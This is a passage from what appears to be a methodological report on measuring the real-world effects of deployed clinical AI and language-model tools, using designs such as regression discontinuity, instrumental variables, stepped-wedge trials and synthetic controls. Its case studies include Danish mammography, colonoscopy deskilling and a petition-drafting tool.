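X is the score, and the arrows mean that x approaches the cutoff c from above and from below. The analyst fits a line to the outcomes on each side, within a window around c, and measures the gap between the lines at c. The gap estimates the rule's average effect on people at the cutoff if average outcomes would otherwise have changed smoothly there. The estimate may not apply to people with very different scores.

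Doctors did not always follow the D-dimer rule, so crossing the cutoff changed whether a patient had the scan in only about a quarter of cases, judging by the published intervals. Crossing it changed kidney filtration by −0.1 units (95% confidence interval −1.2 to 1.1). Dividing that effect by the share of cases gives −0.4 units (interval −4.9 to 4.0) for the patients who had the scan because of their result. Statisticians call these patients compliers and this version of the design fuzzy.

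### The Danish second reader

The Danish screening programme used this kind of rule to decide which mammograms had one reader instead of two. The software's ten-point scale is based on a raw score from 0 to 98, according to *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness*. Vejborg puts the first cutoff for single reading at a raw score of 36.

By the end of 2022, radiologists had recalled 0.40% of the women in the single-reading group and 6.65% of the others. Most of that gap must come from the women's different risks. An evaluator with the programme's records could isolate the effect of the second reader in four steps:

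1. Plot the recall rate against the raw score.
2. Fit one line to scores from 26 to 35 and another to scores from 36 to 45.
3. Extend both lines to 36 and measure the gap. If they reached 0.8% on the single-reading side and 2.0% on the other (invented figures), the second reader would add 12 recalls per 1,000 women at the cutoff.
4. Repeat the calculation for things that the rule cannot change, such as the women's age and the time since their last mammogram, and at invented cutoffs such as 25. A jump in any of these would cast doubt on the result.

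The software computes the score from the image, so nobody could push a woman over the cutoff to get her a second reader.

The result would measure the effect of double reading compared with single reading for borderline mammograms. It would not measure the effect of AI, because the software analysed the mammograms in both groups. It also would not apply to a mammogram with a raw score of 95, where the software's marks might matter most.

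Even this narrow effect has more than one part. *Use of Mammography AI Leads to 12 Percent CDR Increase* (Hall, 2024) reports that radiologists knew which mammograms the software had classed as normal, so crossing the cutoff changed what the readers expected as well as how many there were. The software's marks on the images may change too. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* describes the same software as marking only findings of intermediate or elevated risk, a category that starts at 8 on the ten-point scale. In May 2022 the programme moved its cutoff to between 7 and 8. If the Danish software followed the vendor's categories, a woman just above the new cutoff got both a second reader and marks on her images. The original cutoff, between 5 and 6, gives a cleaner comparison because women on neither side would have had marks.

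But the original cutoff lasted only five and a half months, and few women near it have cancer. Among the 117,709 examinations in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, radiologists found cancer at screening or before the next screen in 15 of the 11,960 women who scored 5 and 18 of the 11,082 who scored 6. The Danish programme probably had about 3,000 women at each score in those months, four or five of them with cancer. That is enough women to measure the effect on recalls, but too few cancers to measure the effect on missed cancers.

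The later cutoff has years of data, but the analysis there still has modest statistical power. With 35,000 women at each score, we would expect about 40 interval cancers among those who scored 7. Fitting a line on each side of the cutoff, rather than comparing averages, roughly doubles the standard error. The analysis would reliably detect an increase in interval cancers only if single reading more than doubled them.

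### The day the cutoff moved

A woman who scored 6 or 7 on 2 May 2022 had two readers, and a woman with the same score on 3 May had one. An evaluator can treat the date as the running variable and compare the weeks on either side. This estimates the effect of removing the second reader for everyone who scored 6 or 7, rather than only for women at the edge of the band. It assumes that nothing else changed at that date.

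Recall across the whole programme fell by 0.43 percentage points after the change, and the new rule could have caused almost all of this. Women who scored 6 or 7 accounted for 19% of the 117,709 examinations, and radiologists recalled 2.8% of these women. If single reading with AI cut that rate to 0.7%, overall recall would fall by 0.19 × 2.1 = 0.4 percentage points. A rate of 0.7% is plausible given the 0.40% recall rate in the whole Danish low-score group.

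The programme could distinguish this from a drift back to normal by calculating recall for each score. The new rule would lower recall only among women who scored 6 or 7, while drift would lower it at every score. This is a difference-in-differences comparison before and after the date the rule changed, with the unaffected scores as controls.

Something else does seem to have changed. Of the invasive cancers found before 3 May, 85.5% had not reached the lymph nodes, compared with 70.2% of those found afterwards. Lauritzen and colleagues suggest that small numbers and monthly variation may explain this. But their totals imply about 175 cancers in each period, which makes the fall about 3.5 standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The new rule is also an unlikely explanation, since only about 2% of the cancers found at screening in the 117,709 examinations had a score of 6 or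 7. The women, or the delays before their screening, probably differed between the two periods, and this could have affected recall too.

### When an alert changes the next score

A mammogram gets one score, but hospital alert systems score each patient many times. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) studied software at Stanford Hospital that estimates every 15 minutes how likely a patient is to deteriorate. When the score reached 65, the patient's nurse and doctor received an alert and instructions to meet and go through a checklist.

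The researchers used each patient's highest score as the running variable. Among about 950 patients within seven points of the cutoff of 65, the alert reduced a combined measure of emergency team calls, transfers to intensive care and cardiac arrests by 10.4 percentage points (interval 0.8 to 20.1). They also ran the analysis on patients whose scores no clinician saw and found no significant jump at the cutoff (+2.7 points, interval −3.7 to 9.1), so the cutoff alone probably did not create the effect.

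Staff decide on calls and transfers, though, and a doctor who has just met with the nurse may see less need for a formal call. The estimate for deaths in hospital was −0.4 points, with an interval from −6.4 to 5.6, so the study cannot show whether the alert saved lives.

The highest score also creates a technical problem. Suppose a patient triggers an alert at 66, and early treatment prevents a rise to 80. The highest score is now 66, so a patient who was heading for 80 joins the group just above the cutoff and makes it sicker than the group just below. Hait (2026), in *Maximum Scores and Treatment Feedback in Regression Discontinuity Designs*, shows that if alerts only ever lower later scores, or only ever raise them, the bias is

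bias = (jump in the density of patients at the cutoff ÷ density just above it) × (difference in untreated risk)

The second factor compares the added patients with those just below the cutoff. If the added patients make up 10% of the patients just above it, and their untreated risk is 20 points higher than that of patients just below, the bias is two points against the alert. If alerts only added patients, a continuous density of scores at the cutoff would rule out this bias. But if alerts lower some scores and raise others, the number of patients just above the cutoff can stay the same while the mix changes. In one of Hait's examples, an alert that actually cuts bad outcomes by four points appears to increase them by one.

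Gallo and colleagues found no jump in the number of patients at the cutoff, though a sample of 950 could miss a modest one, and little delay between the first score of 65 and the highest score. Feedback that only lowered scores would also probably have hidden a benefit rather than created one, so it is a poor explanation for their result. An evaluator who has every score can use the first one as the running variable instead. Some patients who start below the cutoff cross it later, so this design is fuzzy and recovers the true effect only if early and late alerts work equally well.

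### Radiologists who follow the software and radiologists who don't

In many hospitals, the next scan goes to whichever radiologist is free, so which radiologist reads a patient's scan is close to random. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues found that some radiologists rejected half of the software's positive flags for pulmonary embolism, while others accepted nearly all of them. They plan to use this variation to estimate the effect on patients.

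The method uses an instrumental variable, which is something that changes the treatment a person gets but affects the outcome in no other way. Here the instrument Z is how often the patient's radiologist accepts flags on other patients' scans. If A is 1 when the radiologist accepts the flag on this patient's scan, the effect of accepting it is

effect = [E(Y | Z high) − E(Y | Z low)] / [E(A | Z high) − E(A | Z low)]

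Suppose one group of radiologists accepts 95% of flags and 6.0% of its flagged patients die within 30 days, while another group accepts 75% and 6.4% die. The effect of accepting a flag is then −0.4 ÷ 0.20 = −2 percentage points, or two fewer deaths per 100 patients whose diagnosis depends on who reads the scan.

This estimand leaves out patients with obvious clots, whom every radiologist diagnoses. It also does not measure the effect of having the software, because even the sceptical radiologists see the alerts.

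The method depends on three assumptions that could fail in this hospital system:

- Assignment must be close to random. Radiologists rejected 18.5% of flags during day shifts and 15.4% at night, when more of the scans came from emergency departments, so an analyst should compare radiologists who work at the same site and on the same shift.
- The radiologist must affect the patient only by accepting or rejecting the flag. Those who accept more flags may also write clearer reports or telephone the ward sooner.
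- A flag that a sceptical radiologist accepts must be one that a trusting radiologist would accept too. This is doubtful. Radiologists who seldom looked at the software's preview image agreed with 81% of its flags, and so did those who looked most often. The first group may have been ignoring the software and the second checking it, in which case they would reject different scans.

The estimates would also be imprecise. The software flagged about 5,700 scans with usable data, and with the invented death rates above, the interval would run from about eight fewer deaths per 100 to four more.

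### Days without the software

An outage can serve as a natural experiment. If chest X-ray software fails on a Tuesday, an evaluator can compare that day with other Tuesdays in nearby weeks. This assumes that the failure was unrelated to that day's patients or staff and affected only the software. The comparison would be invalid if a network fault also delayed the images, or if the software cleared its backlog once it was working again, because those scans would get their scores late rather than never.

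Outages are usually too rare to study outcomes with. Twelve days of outages at 300 X-rays a day cover 3,600 X-rays, about 20 of them from patients with lung cancer. A sample that size might show an effect on reporting times, but not on the stage of the cancers.

Managers can get more data by switching the software, or one of its functions, on and off on randomly chosen days, as LungIMPACT did with prioritisation. Randomising within each fortnight keeps the number of Mondays and Fridays similar in both groups. The analysis should compare all patients by whether their day was assigned to "on" or "off", and its standard errors should allow for patients on the same day sharing staff.

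The main threat is carry-over. Suppose an X-ray from an "off" day is still waiting when an "on" day starts. The software moves flagged X-rays from the "on" day ahead of it, so it waits longer, and the comparison overstates the time saved. Leaving a gap of a few days between "on" and "off" periods, and excluding results from the gap, can reduce the problem.

Both designs estimate what happens when staff who normally have the software lose it for a day. This effect may differ from the effect of introducing the software, because radiologists may have changed how they read images while they had it.

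### Building a comparison from other regions

Even if every region has the system today, old records may cover months when some regions did not. If only one region had adopted it by then, and no other region resembles it, an analyst can build a synthetic control, a weighted average of other regions whose past results match those of the adopter:

Ŷ₀ₜ = w₁Y₁ₜ + w₂Y₂ₜ + … + wₙYₙₜ

Y₁ₜ is the first comparison region's result at time t, Y₂ₜ is the second's, and so on. The weights w are zero or more and add up to 1. The analyst chooses them using only data from before adoption.

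Suppose Region A recalled 2.4%, 2.6% and 2.5% of women in the three years before it adopted AI. Over the same years, Region B recalled 2.0%, 2.2% and 2.1%, and Region C recalled 3.0%, 3.2% and 3.1%. A synthetic region that weights B by 0.6 and C by 0.4 matches Region A's rates exactly. If B recalls 2.0% and C recalls 2.9% in the next year, the synthetic region's rate is 0.6 × 2.0 + 0.4 × 2.9 = 2.36%. An actual rate of 2.1% in Region A would mean that AI cut recall by about 0.26 percentage points.

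The method estimates the effect on that one region after adoption. It assumes that a mixture that matched the region in the past would have continued to match it without the system, and that nothing else happened to any of the regions.

An evaluator could try this in Denmark if the other four regions were still reading without AI. The fit may be poor, because the Capital Region's recall rate before the launch was 3.09% when the national rate was about 2.4%, and a weighted average of the other regions can't exceed the highest rate among them. Analysts usually test the result by treating each comparison region in turn as the adopter and checking whether the real adopter stands out. With only five regions, the smallest possible P value is 0.2, so the test could never reach the usual significance level.

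### Holdouts and new versions

A holdout is a randomly chosen group that goes without the system, or stays on an old version, after everyone else has it. In breast screening, this could mean sending some women's mammograms to two radiologists without AI. Those women would get the previous standard of care, but the programme would need more radiologist time. Comparing them with the women screened using AI would estimate the current system's effect relative to the old method, for all the women it serves, at the time of the study.

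The size of the holdout determines how small a difference a programme can detect. Suppose one screens 90,000 women a year and holds out one in ten. At Denmark's rate of about 2.8 interval cancers per 1,000 women, the holdout would have roughly 100 after four years, and the programme could reliably detect a difference of about 30% in the interval cancer rate. If it split the women equally, it could detect a difference of about 18%.

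*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends fixing the model version throughout the study. If the radiologists in one department discuss cases and share a queue, managers may need to randomise whole departments rather than individual women.

When managers will not withhold the system from anyone, they can still estimate the effect of an upgrade by randomising people between the current version and the next. Developers can do part of this work with few resources by running both versions on old images, as researchers did with the 117,709 examinations. With a cutoff of 7, version 1.7 of the software would send 80,136 examinations to a single reader and version 2.1 would send 80,483. The single-reader group would include 93 women with cancer under the old version and 77 under the new one. The whole reduction was in cancers that radiologists had found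 at screening, which fell from 32 to 10, while interval cancers rose from 61 to 67.

Running both versions on old images shows which women would lose their second reader, but not whether one radiologist would still find their cancers. A randomised comparison could show this, and it could be much smaller if it randomised only the women the two versions place on different sides of the cutoff.

Comparing each version only with the previous one can hide a slow decline. If each of five updates raises the number of missed cancers by 5%, too little for its own trial to detect, then after the fifth update the system misses 28% more than the original. Keeping a small group permanently on the original method would eventually reveal this.

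### Switching on one hospital at a time

A service can introduce a new system, or upgrade an existing one, through a stepped-wedge trial, in which sites switch over in random order, as in Houston. Every site eventually gets the system, so managers accept this design more easily than a permanent holdout. The Houston investigators chose it partly because they were reluctant to withhold software they already thought worked. The trial estimates the average effect of having the system switched on, and its main assumption is that the analysis has adjusted correctly for changes over time.

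In Houston, all four hospitals sent their scans to the stroke software from the first day, but the alerts stayed off until each hospital's start date. Staff could therefore fix technical problems beforehand without seeing the alerts. In addition to the 11-minute saving between arrival and thrombectomy, Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues report a 9.8-minute saving between the first CT scan and thrombectomy. Almost all of the saving therefore came after the scan, when the alerts should have their effect.

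The Houston trial showed much less about recovery. After adjustment for age, stroke severity and early brain damage, the odds of being independent at 90 days were 1.3 times as high with the alerts, but the interval ran from 0.42 to 4.0, so the data are compatible with both serious harm and a very large benefit. The trial had 243 patients. If saving 11 minutes raised the share of patients who recover their independence from 36% to 38%, a trial would need about 18,000 patients to detect the difference reliably, and more if hospitals differ.

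The trial also included only patients who had a thrombectomy. If the alerts changed which patients doctors chose to treat, the groups with and without alerts would differ despite the random order. *Effect Of Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection On Endovascular Therapy Treatment Rate* (Sheth, 2023), a cluster-randomised trial from one of the Houston investigators, offers some reassurance, because the software did not significantly change how many patients with a blocked artery had a thrombectomy. This result also gives some reason to doubt that software caused the rise in thrombectomies in England.

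Planning to introduce a system in random steps does not guarantee that the published estimate will use those steps. *Predicting and Responding to Clinical Deterioration in Hospitalized Patients* (Holdsworth, Kling and colleagues, 2021) outlines a stepped-wedge study of an AI deterioration alert at Stanford. The hospital later switched on such an alert unit by unit, but Gallo and colleagues based their estimate on the score cutoff.

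### Two checks for any design

A negative-control outcome is one that the system cannot affect but that other changes probably would. If it changes when the system is introduced, something else caused the change. The lymph-node figures in Denmark were a negative control because the new cutoff could hardly have changed them.

The time to the clot-dissolving drug is a possible negative control for Houston. Doctors can decide on the drug from a plain CT scan, while the software looks for blocked arteries on a second scan with contrast. If the stroke teams had become faster at everything, the time to the drug should also have fallen. It fell by 3.5 minutes, which was not statistically significant (interval −9.1 to 2.2).

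This is less reassuring than it seems, because 3.5 minutes is about 12% of the usual 30-minute wait for the drug, and 11.2 minutes is about 11% of the usual 100-minute wait for a thrombectomy. A general speed-up of about 11% would explain both, and Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues acknowledge that staff may have moved faster because colleagues could see their response times. The alerts' messaging system may also have sped up the drug, in which case the time to the drug is not a true negative control. A better one might be the time to the drug among stroke patients without a blocked artery, for whom the software should send no alert.

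Target trial emulation starts with a protocol for the randomised trial the evaluator would ideally run. The protocol specifies who is eligible, which courses of action the trial compares, when assignment happens, when follow-up starts and which outcome counts. The evaluator then copies each part as closely as the records allow. In a randomised trial, eligibility, assignment and the start of follow-up coincide, so any gap between them in the emulation is a warning of possible bias.

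*Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* would fail this check. In this study, 2,906 hospital patients triggered an AI alert. The AI-guided group was the 1,409 patients whom staff reassessed or treated within 24 hours, and the usual-care group was the other 1,497. Cardiac arrests occurred in 1.06% of the AI-guided group (about 15 patients) and 2.07% of the usual-care group (about 31 patients).

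But a patient who had an arrest two hours after the alert, before anyone came, was counted under usual care by definition. Suppose reassessment did nothing, and 16 of the 46 arrests happened before staff could respond. All 16 would count against usual care, and the other 30 would split about evenly, giving 15 arrests with reassessment and 31 with usual care. We would expect the study's result even from a useless alert if about a third of the arrests came that early. The true share could be smaller, and staff may have gone first to the sickest patients, which would bias the comparison against reassessment.

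A trial would have assigned patients at the moment of the alert. The evaluator could come closer to this by starting follow-up for everyone 24 hours after the alert and excluding patients who had already had an arrest. That would remove the timing error, but not the differences between patients staff chose to reassess and the rest.

### Choosing a design

The table compares the designs on the three problems that can look like a benefit. No design stops an evaluator from mistaking higher throughput for better outcomes, so the last column shows whether each one usually provides enough data to study outcomes directly.

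| Design | What it needs | Handles secular trends? | Handles selection effects? | Enough data on outcomes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression discontinuity at a score | Exact scores, a known cutoff and many people near it | Yes | Yes, near the cutoff | Only for common outcomes, or after years |
| Change of cutoff on a known date | Scores, dates and groups that the change did not affect | Partly, through the unaffected groups | Yes, if the mix of people is stable | Rarely |
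| Instrumental variable | Near-random assignment to professionals who use the AI differently | Yes, within the same site and period | Yes, if the instrument has no other effect | Yes, but with wide intervals |
| Outage | An exact log of unplanned failures | Yes, with nearby days | Usually | No |
| Random on and off days | A switch, and little carry-over | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it runs long enough |
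| Synthetic control | Long records from regions without the system | Yes, if the past match would have held | Partly | Yes, but for one region |
| Holdout | Permission to keep some people on the old method | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it is large |
| Random comparison of versions | Two versions running together | Yes | Yes | Yes, but only for the upgrade |
| Stepped-wedge trial | Many sites and a random order | Yes, with adjustment for time | Yes | Only with many sites and patients |

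## Does an early effect last?

An effect measured at one time after launch may be different a year later. Early estimates are too low if staff need months to learn how to use a system, which may be why one of the Beijing hospitals saw most of its time saving only in the second year. They are too high if staff work more carefully while a tool is new and managers are watching, then go back to old habits. Staff may also come to trust the software too much, or lose skills they no longer practise. The patients and the software also change over time, which can change the effect.

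An evaluator can look for such changes by estimating the effect separately for each period since launch, as in an event study. In a staggered rollout, the third-year estimate comes only from sites that adopted at least three years ago. If those sites benefited more because they were better run, the effect would seem to grow even if it stayed constant at every site. The evaluator should use the same sites for each period's estimate.

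### Learning or over-reliance?

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues found that radiologists using pulmonary embolism software rejected 30% of its positive flags in the first year and 12% by the second, after which the rate roughly levelled off. Radiologists may have learned from their patients' outcomes that the flags were usually right, or they may have stopped checking the flags properly, which psychologists call automation bias.

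An invented example shows why the rejection rate cannot settle this. Suppose that 88 of every 100 flags are correct and 12 are false.

| | Correct flags rejected | False flags rejected | Total rejected | False flags accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 20 | 10 | 30 | 2 |
| Second year, if radiologists learned | 2 | 10 | 12 | 2 |
| Second year, if radiologists deferred | 8 | 4 | 12 | 8 |

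Radiologists who learned would miss far fewer clots and raise no more false alarms. Radiologists who deferred would also miss fewer clots, but they would diagnose four times as many clots that do not exist. Those patients would unnecessarily take blood thinners, which can cause serious bleeding.

To tell learning from over-reliance, an evaluator needs to know which flags were correct. Independent radiologists could re-read a random sample of flagged scans from each year without seeing the software's output or the original report. The sample must include flags that radiologists accepted, because over-reliance would lead them to accept false ones. The radiologists learned if they kept rejecting false flags at the same rate, and were deferring to the software if that rate fell too.

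The hospital's records provide only limited evidence. Some patients had a second scan within 30 days of a radiologist rejecting the software's flag. In 31% of these cases, the radiologist and the software both found a clot on the second scan, and in 65% neither did. The percentages imply that there were only about 26 such patients, and a clot on the second scan may have formed after the first.

The trend in rejection rates also reversed among the most sceptical radiologists. At the 95th percentile, the rate fell from about 65% to 30% by the second year, then rose to about 50% by the fifth. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have deferred to the AI too much at first and then regained their independence. But different people may occupy that percentile each year, and radiologists who see few flags can have extreme rates by chance. The vendor also improved the interface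 during the study, which could have changed how often radiologists accepted flags.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

Doctors who rely on software may do worse without it. Evidence on this comes mainly from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software marks possible growths on the screen. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. It is a surrogate, but patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

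Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. The centres were in a randomised trial, so they used the software on some days and not on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without it in the three months after. The same 19 experienced doctors performed both sets.

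| | Colonoscopies | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the software arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, software off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, software on | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the fall was real and the software caused it, the benefit of AI depends on what it is compared with. Detection with the software on was three points higher than with it off, but three points lower than before the centres had it. Neither three-point difference is statistically significant. Still, a trial that randomises days could show a gain even while patients do worse than before the launch. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that such a fall may explain part of the benefit in earlier randomised trials.

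But the six-point fall comes from a before-and-after comparison. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed capacity for patients on waiting lists. The centres did 795 diagnostic colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second. The patients seen without AI were somewhat younger and more often male. Adjusting for age and sex barely changed the result. However, the researchers did not know why more than a third of the patients had been referred, so the adjustment may have missed other differences.

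Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, argues in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the heavier workload could have lowered detection. He also doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead.

The fall was also uneven. The five female doctors' rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, and the 14 male doctors' rate from 25.2% to 22.4%, so five people account for about two thirds of the overall drop. Rates fell most at the centres where they started highest, which Budzyń and colleagues say could be regression to the mean. But that does not easily explain why rates fell at all four centres, since unusually low rates should have risen.

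Doctors found about as many advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, as before (0.063 per colonoscopy, against 0.062). That is mildly reassuring, but the confidence interval includes a drop of about half.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue in a letter that doctors may be shifting their attention to other parts of the examination, and that this becomes unsafe only if hospitals let the ability to work without AI disappear. In a reply to this and other criticism, three of the study's investigators describe their work as hypothesis-generating and call for rigorous trials.

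### Two studies that found no decline

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with detection software. They counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 mm.

Among the seven inexperienced doctors, the detection rate was 31.9% before the software, 39.5% with it and 36.3% after its removal. Most of the remaining increase came from a change in who did the colonoscopies. Three doctors who had started with below-average rates did only 14 to 25 each in the last phase, so the group's rate would have been 35.8% even if every doctor had kept their original rate. After adjustment, the odds of finding a growth after removal were 1.03 times the original odds (interval 0.79 to 1.34), so there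 is little sign of lasting learning.

The six experienced doctors' rate went from 28.3% to 26.7% to 27.2%. The interval for the change between the first and last phases (odds ratio 0.76 to 1.12) includes a fall of about five points, so the study does not rule out a loss of skill nearly as large as the one in Poland.

The two studies also measured different things. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using the software by the last phase, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using the software. That would not help a hospital that plans to keep the software but loses access to it for a day.

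In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) studied a Japanese hospital that put detection software in half of its examination rooms, so doctors worked both with and without it. Unaided detection did not decline over three years. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), Okumura and colleagues accept that doctors may have carried skills learned from the software into unaided examinations, which makes its direct effect hard to isolate. Doctors may also improve through practice over that time, which could hide some loss of skill.

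On this evidence, a loss of unaided skill is plausible but unproven, and its size is unknown.

### A threshold that was out of date

Software can also go wrong because its surroundings have changed. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested Google's mammography system at 12 NHS sites in London run by two screening services. The system analysed 9,266 women's mammograms silently, so its results did not affect anyone's care.

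The system scores each mammogram and recommends recall if the score passes a threshold. The researchers had set the thresholds using older mammograms, mostly from 2016, and the test began in late 2023. They checked the results after about two weeks and raised the thresholds.

| Recall rate | Software, original threshold | Human first reader, same period | Software, new threshold | Human first reader, same period |
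|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service 1 | 11.3% | 3.8% | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Service 2 | 12.3% | 5.3% | 10.0% | 4.7% |

The software distinguished cancers from healthy breasts as well as before, with an AUC of 0.98 in both the old and new data. But its scores had shifted, so the old threshold flagged many more healthy women. One likely cause is newer equipment. In the older data, the software recalled 10.9% of women whose images came from a newer model of mammography machine, compared with 6.3% for an older model from the same manufacturer. The human readers had also become more selective since 2016.

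Kelly and colleagues wanted the software's recall rate to be no more than two percentage points above the first reader's. The new threshold achieved this at one service but left a gap of more than five percentage points at the other.

They adjusted the threshold by recall rate because they did not yet know which women had cancer. That fixes the workload, but a higher threshold can also miss more cancers, and the whole test had only 73 screen-detected cancers, too few to show whether it did. A rise in recalls may even be correct if more of the women have cancer. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) warns that updating a model or threshold too early or too often can mean reacting to random noise. The gap at the London sites was far too large to be noise, but Kelly and colleagues saw marked variation from week to week, so smaller adjustments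 would need more data.

### Does a trial of one version apply to the next?

Earlier evidence may also no longer apply after a change of version or threshold. *Just Trial Once* (2025) studies when one trial's result can carry over to a later model. It assumes that a model affects outcomes only through its output for each patient and its overall performance. Performance matters because people may respond differently to the same output from a tool they have found unreliable. Even if two versions give the same output for 95% of patients, a trial of the old version may not describe the new one's effect on those patients, because changes in the other 5% can alter how much doctors trust the tool.

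### When a successful warning looks wrong

Some AI systems predict an event that staff can prevent, and when they do, the prediction looks wrong in the records. Suppose software warns about 100 of every 1,000 hospital patients, and 40 of those 100 would deteriorate seriously without help. Once staff see the warnings, they prevent 30 of those 40 cases.

| Per 1,000 patients | Staff do not see the warnings | Staff act on the warnings |
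|---|---|---|
| Deteriorations among the 100 flagged patients | 40 | 10 |
| Deteriorations among the other 900 | 18 | 18 |
| Share of warnings that came true | 40% | 10% |
| Share of deteriorations with a warning | 69% | 36% |
| All deteriorations | 58 | 28 |

Both accuracy measures fall sharply, even though 30 patients are better off. A manager who monitored only accuracy might switch the software off. A developer might retrain the model on the new records, and it would then estimate a 10% risk for patients like these. If the hospital's threshold for a warning is 20%, the warnings would stop and the 30 deteriorations would no longer be prevented.

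*Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) describes the same difficulty with EuroSCORE2, a heart risk score. Refitting the score to current patients would estimate their risk after doctors had seen the existing score and possibly acted on it.

The reverse can also happen. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of radiotherapy for end-stage cancer. A hospital uses a model that predicts survival from how fast a tumour grows, and treats only the patients with slow-growing tumours because they are predicted to live longest. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds treatment from the patients it would help.

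Suppose there are 100 patients with slow tumours and 100 with fast ones, and 60 of those with slow tumours survive six months. Of those with fast tumours, 40 would survive six months with radiotherapy, but only 25 do without it. The policy of withholding radiotherapy from them therefore leads to 15 more deaths in that period, while the model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.68 because the gap in survival between the two groups has widened.

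Van Amsterdam and colleagues also consider calibration, the match between predicted risks and observed rates. In the setting they analyse, a model that is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it has not changed patient outcomes, so it is useless for treatment decisions.

The direct solution is to hide the output for a random few patients. *DEPLOYR* (2023), a framework for running models inside Stanford's medical records, can randomise this way, and analysts can weight the results to recover the model's true accuracy. If the hospital in the example hid ten of the 100 warnings, about four of those patients would deteriorate instead of one. The evaluator would learn that the warnings were still right 40% of the time, but staff could have prevented three of those deteriorations. A hospital may reasonably refuse to hide warnings it already knows to work, but agree to do so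 when their benefit is in doubt.

The problem is smaller for software that detects a disease already present, because treating a clot does not change whether it was on the scan.

### What to measure again

Evaluators should fix the follow-up dates before launch, for instance at three months, one year and three years, and publish the result from each. Someone who checks a useless system every month has about a one in four chance of seeing a statistically significant benefit at least once in the first year, and may be tempted to end the evaluation at that point.

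Each follow-up should include a check of how well clinicians perform without the AI. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend auditing results with and without AI separately, and scheduling periods of work or simulation without the software. The hospital should choose the days without AI at random. It also needs the unaided rate from before the launch, because comparing days with and without AI cannot show that performance has declined on both. Detecting a fall in the unaided rate from 28% to 22% with 80% probability takes about 800 colonoscopies in each period, which is feasible for a group of centres but not for one doctor.

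A hospital that tests each new version of an AI system on the same images should also have clinicians review recent cases, because a fixed set can't show whether the patients have changed. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) recommends using both methods to check software that grades another system's output.

The hospital should log the date of every change to the software's version, threshold and interface, to the scanners, and to the rules for who gets scanned. An analyst can then check whether a change in results began with an update or months before it.

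## What have studies of deployed language models found?

Large language models can help people quickly produce more text and computer code. Most studies of deployed models measure the amount of output or the time the work takes. A few also measure what happened to the people the work was for, in petitions, customer support, pay, software and primary care.

### Better petitions with no better results

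Change.org is a website where people publish petitions and collect signatures. In 2023 it added a tool, built on an OpenAI language model, that drafts a petition from a short description of the cause. Users in the United States, Britain and Canada got full access on 2 October, eleven weeks before users in Australia. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026) uses Australia as the control in a difference-in-differences analysis of 279,131 petitions, 237,020 from before the tool and 42,111 from those eleven weeks.

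| Measure | Usual level | Effect of access (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Median length | 110 words | +54 words (47 to 60) |
| Reading difficulty | US school grade 8 | +1.5 grades (1.1 to 1.8) |
| Average similarity between petitions, from −1 to 1 | 0.24 | +0.056 (0.049 to 0.063) |
| Share with a comment within 30 days | About 35% | −2.5 points (−6.4 to +1.3) |

Independent raters scored the petitions written with access to the language model nearly one standard deviation higher for both writing quality and persuasiveness, but the share that reached ten signatures did not improve.

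Writing quality was a poor surrogate for a petition's success. Before the tool arrived, well-written petitions drew more comments and signatures, so a manager could reasonably have expected better drafts to bring more support. Afterwards, quality predicted success weakly or even negatively. Corpus and colleagues suggest that people may feel less ownership of a petition they did not write and so share it less, that the drafts may lack local detail, or that readers may distrust text that looks machine-written. They cannot tell from their data which explanation is right.

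The estimates are intention-to-treat effects, because they compare countries with and without access. Corpus and colleagues estimate that the tool wrote over half of the petitions published by people with access to it. If the tool affected only those petitions, the top of the interval, 1.3 points, corresponds to a gain of at most about 2.7 points per petition it wrote.

The comparison removes trends that all four countries shared. It also addresses selection among writers, because everyone in a country got access together and the number of people writing petitions did not change noticeably. Its main weakness is that Australia is the only control country. Australia's national referendum on 14 October 2023, for example, might have changed how people used the site. A synthetic control that added New Zealand and India gave similar results.

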